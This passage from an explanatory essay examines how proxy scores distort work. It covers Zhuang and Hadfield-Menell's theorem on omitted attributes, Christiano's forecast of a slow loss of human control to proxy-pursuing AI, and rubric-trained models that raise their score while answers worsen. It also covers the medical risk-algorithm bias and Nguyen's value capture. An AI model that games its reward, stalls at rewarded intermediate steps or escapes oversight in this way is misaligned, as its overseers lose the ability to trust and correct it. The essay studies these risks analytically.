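| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout. Total value rises at first, because the site had too little revenue and engagement, and then falls below where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible level. If one of them were any higher, the machine could take a little more from it, spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute and score better. This may be harmless if the lowest level is tolerable. But their main theorem shows that value eventually falls below any given level if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and if an omitted attribute can sink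 low enough. The result holds whatever method the machine uses to raise its reward.

The cases meet these assumptions to different degrees. Completeness and conciseness compete directly in a medical answer. In English general practice, care that earned payments competed less directly with care that didn't, because the government added money when it introduced the payments. The theorem also assumes a machine that pursues only its reward. A family doctor has professional reasons to order a blood test that earns no points, but in rubric training only the model's initial tendencies counteract the reward.

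The theorem also assumes that the reward never changes. U.S. News, the NHS and OpenAI all revised or abandoned a score, although U.S. News had published its list for 36 years before its large revision in 2023. Finally, the theorem assumes that an omitted quality can fall a long way. Professional standards and laws often prevent this, which suggests a remedy that needs no new score. A minimum standard, such as the European right to human help with financial services, limits how much customers can lose even if the seller's count of resolutions stays the same.

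The model therefore explains the direction of the losses better than their size. It also explains why a score can help at first and do harm later, even if its formula stays the same. In England, care that the payments didn't reward showed no overall shortfall in their first year but had fallen behind its trend by the third.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways out. If the machine must hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably designed reward is a real gain. That is hard to arrange, because the machine would have to avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of things. The alternative is to keep changing the reward. The designers should reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, defined as

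sensitivity = value added by a small increase ÷ resources it uses

On the website, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1 ÷ (2*s*). At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for well-being, so the designers were right to reward revenue. Midway, all four attributes have a sensitivity of 0.1, and the designers should stop or choose a new reward.

This guarantee holds only near the current state, and only if the machine gives up an omitted attribute solely when doing so gains a rewarded one. If the machine might destroy a great deal of well-being for a trivial gain in revenue, the only safe policy in the model is to switch it off immediately.

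A reward can fail even when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward for reaching a goal that also gives a little credit for a step towards it. In its main example, the machine can stay at the intermediate step and collect, on average, a twentieth of the goal's reward each time. Reaching the goal brings more reward at once, but little follows for a long time, so the machine gets more overall by never finishing. The payments for mental health care plans carried a similar risk, because a plan is useful only if it leads to better care.

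### Christiano's forecast

In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI would make these problems much worse. He contrasts easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crime or persuading someone, with related goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime or helping someone find out what is true. A machine can pursue easily measured goals by trying a huge number of strategies and keeping whatever works. But nobody can work out by trial and error whether voting for a certain candidate would lead to the kind of society the voter wants.

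Institutions already favour measurable goals, and Christiano expected machine learning to strengthen that preference. He described a possible "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which human reasoning about the future gradually loses influence to systems that pursue proxies, and the proxies drift away from what people care about.

The forecast describes how people might fail, but in a reply to readers Christiano said his median outcome was that people solve the problem of AI's intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe. In the bad scenario, people would struggle to notice the problem because the facts revealing it would be too complicated for a person to follow. They might train AI systems to take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable, and the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong.

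Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted in the same discussion that the world would stay in such a state for long. He thought that if AI systems were fairly well aligned with what people want, people would use them to build better ones and to undo harm such as the manipulation caused by maximising clicks. If people had already lost the power to do this, he expected them to lose nearly all control over the future.

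Rubric training gives the forecast some support. An automatic process kept raising the training score while making answers longer and less relevant, which nobody intended. But researchers found the problem by comparing the answers in another way and had partial repairs within the year, which counts against the forecast. Those answers were short enough to read. Nobody can read 17 million lines of Lean, but people rely on a checker they have good reason to trust. The forecast concerns work that people can neither read nor check, and none of the eight cases fully tests it.

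### Whether anyone announced the change

The scoring rules were rarely secret. U.S. News published its weights, the NHS published its points, and Intercom's terms explain when silence counts as a resolution. The effects on the work got much less attention. A law school could move aid from poor students to high scorers one offer at a time, without anyone proposing it as a policy. The developers who generated medical rubrics probably never decided that 90% of the weight should go to adding content. In mathematics, by contrast, Terence Tao pointed out on the day of the announcement that nobody had yet digested the Riemann proof.

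Whether a loss is noticed depends partly on who bears it. Deans, maintainers and mathematicians handle the work themselves, know what good work looks like and can object in public. A patient whose eye appointment is cancelled sees only that cancellation, and a customer who gives up on a chatbot doesn't know how many others did the same. Someone has to collect such experiences before they can serve as evidence.

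### A loss that the score could not show

The score usually didn't show the losses, so people needed a second source of information to notice them. In English hospitals this was clinical incident forms and patient surveys, and in software it was maintainers' opinions of code that had already passed.

American hospitals had a similar problem with software that chose patients for extra care. Many run programmes for people with complex health needs and use an algorithm to give each patient a risk score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a score in the 97th percentile or above automatically identified a patient for enrolment, while patients from the 55th to the 96th could enrol at their doctor's discretion.

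The programmes were meant for the sickest patients, but the algorithm scored patients by how much their care was predicted to cost. Cost seemed a reasonable proxy because sicker people's care generally costs more. But Black patients received less treatment than equally ill white patients, so their care cost less. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

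Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Among those the algorithm rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Checking the algorithm against the costs it was designed to predict would not have revealed this, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. Statisticians call this kind of error label bias, because the fault is in the outcome the algorithm learns to predict.

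The task had changed from finding the sickest patients to finding the most expensive ones, and it took researchers from outside the company that made the algorithm to show how much this mattered. Obermeyer and colleagues explain in the introduction to their study, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that companies usually keep such algorithms private, so outside researchers can document unequal results but can only guess at the cause. These researchers had both the algorithm's predictions and the patients' records.

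The study examined one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. But the manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients across the country and confirmed the bias.

### Value capture

A loss can also go unnoticed because people stop wanting what they have lost. Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) begins with a couple who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, on a long European holiday with friends. The couple refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but the step count was clearer than anything else they cared about.

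Nguyen defines value capture by three conditions. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution or device presents a simplified version of those values, often a number. That version comes to dominate their decisions unmodified. Someone has not been captured if they use a step count to get fitter, ask after a few months whether it is helping, and drop it if it isn't.

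In a variant that Nguyen calls application capture, people still describe their values as before but use the metric to decide whether they have lived up to them. An academic may sincerely claim to care about truth and still judge each article by its citations. This is harder to detect because asking people what they value won't reveal it.

Value capture can be voluntary, and Nguyen doesn't argue that it is always wrong. People buy step counters because they want the motivation. The drawback is that they stop adjusting their goals to suit themselves. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, trying to advance up the standard difficulty scale was miserable. The sport became restorative when Nguyen instead looked for elegant climbs and did them with control. Someone who accepts the scale as the whole point of climbing never discovers this. Institutions also choose measures they can apply uniformly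 to thousands of people, so those measures are unlikely to suit any one person especially well.

Nguyen's main example is law school applicants. Espeland and Sauder read applicants' online discussions and found that most seemed to care directly about the rankings. Students once had to think about what kind of legal education they wanted. Nguyen treats the schools differently, because administrators could chase the ranking under pressure while keeping their own values. The evidence on applicants is mixed, since Frye and Ryan found that they hardly respond to small changes in rank. Applicants who only wanted to attend the highest-ranked school presumably would respond to those changes.

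Complaints about a measure are evidence against capture. Deans who felt anxious about the ranking still had some other idea of a good school, and maintainers who reject code that passes its tests have evidently kept their own standards. Changes after a reward stops are another clue. Recorded performance on many indicators fell soon after Scotland stopped paying family doctors for meeting them, which suggests that the doctors had been responding to the money and had not adopted the indicators as their own goals.

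Accounting researchers have studied a related effect, surrogation, in experiments. *Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) found that managers tend to treat the measures of a strategy as if they were the strategy. The effect was weaker when the managers' pay depended on several measures of the same goal. These experiments show that people can confuse a measure with its purpose, but they don't show that people stop caring about the purpose for years afterwards. The best people to study for that lasting effect would be those who have never worked without the score, such as newer deans or programmers who learned their trade alongside AI.

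### Checking samples by hand

Good evidence supports human review of samples as a way to find problems. It helped answer the charge that Texas's essay software graded more harshly than people do, and it showed that maintainers would not merge some code that passes its tests.

The reviewers need to be free to judge by something other than the scoring criteria. In the study of medical rubrics, judges working without the rubric saw a decline that reviewers would have missed if they had only checked whether the grader applied the rubric correctly.

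Random samples also tend to miss rare problems. A random sample of 300 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects one conversation in 100, but only a 26% chance if the fault affects one in 1,000. People with unusual needs are rare, so a company also has to look where they are likely to be, for example among customers who stopped replying and then cancelled their accounts.

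### Adding and changing measures

The experiments on surrogation give some support for using several measures, but having many of them doesn't guarantee success. The framework for English family doctors began with about 150 indicators and still gave no credit for patients seeing the same doctor. U.S. News also used many measures, but combined them into one score.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses 809 measures of how AI models treat people, such as whether a model helps a student reason towards an answer or just supplies it. Across 48,540 simulated conversations, ten leading models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. A single average would have hidden that difference. Anyone can trace a total back to the separate measures and the conversations behind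 them.

An AI model does the judging, and most experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The users are also simulated, so the benchmark measures how models behave, not what happens to people afterwards.

The clearest success came from replacing a bad proxy. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a version that predicts a combination of cost and health, including the number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that it cut the bias by 86% on one measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend this kind of repeated revision, though here it depended on someone first noticing the problem. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found, in an experiment on new product decisions, that managers were less likely to confuse a measure with the strategy when they had a more flexible system of measures. The benefit appeared when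 business conditions were changing quickly and choosing one investment meant giving up another.

People disagree about who should choose the measures. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* that managers who helped select a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures. Some philosophers want the people affected by a measure to help design it, as staff and beneficiaries of a British charity did with a measure of well-being.

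Ohnesorge (2024), in *We Should Not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, objects that aligning measures with stakeholders' values can produce bad measurement. Early scales ranked earthquakes partly by effects that residents cared about, such as "general panic" or a great disaster. These scales were useful to people in earthquake zones, but the same earthquake could rank at different levels depending on which effect was considered. Seismologists developed a precise measure of size only by leaving residents' concerns out.

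The objection is a good one where the aim is to describe nature. But clerks, schools and models in training, unlike earthquakes, change their behaviour to get a better score. A measure that will guide their work has to be reliable and reward something worth doing, and the people affected often know most about what is worth doing.

### Stating limits and withdrawing scores

There is little evidence that warnings about what a score means work on their own, though they are honest and easy to give. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Most people ignored the report, and governments became very keen to improve their rank even though no reward depended on it.

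Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 AI benchmarks in which 21.7% never defined what they claimed to measure. Yet benchmarks are acquiring legal uses. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks. They note that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several provisions, including those for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. An official who has to classify a model will struggle to use a page of qualifications. Stated limits probably help experts, who can use them to challenge a bad inference, more than they help the wider public.

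Withdrawing a score removes the incentive to distort it but can also end its benefits, as probably happened when England and Scotland stopped paying for some tests and checks. OpenAI did less harm when it withdrew a flawed coding benchmark, because developers could use others, though the replacement it first recommended was also flawed.

### Bias and neglect without scores

All these remedies depend partly on human judgment, which has faults that a score might expose. Long hospital waits and unemployed law graduates, for example, got less attention before scores depended on them. Judgment is also inconsistent, as Texas's essay markers and METR's maintainers showed.

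The hospital algorithm's bias began with decisions that nobody was scoring. Black patients had lower costs because they had received less care, which Obermeyer and colleagues suggest could be explained by poor communication, lack of trust or bias in the health system. A hospital that scrapped the algorithm and left every enrolment to its doctors would be relying on the same system that had produced those unequal costs. To show that Black patients were being passed over, the researchers had to compare the risk score with a second number, a count of each patient's chronic illnesses.
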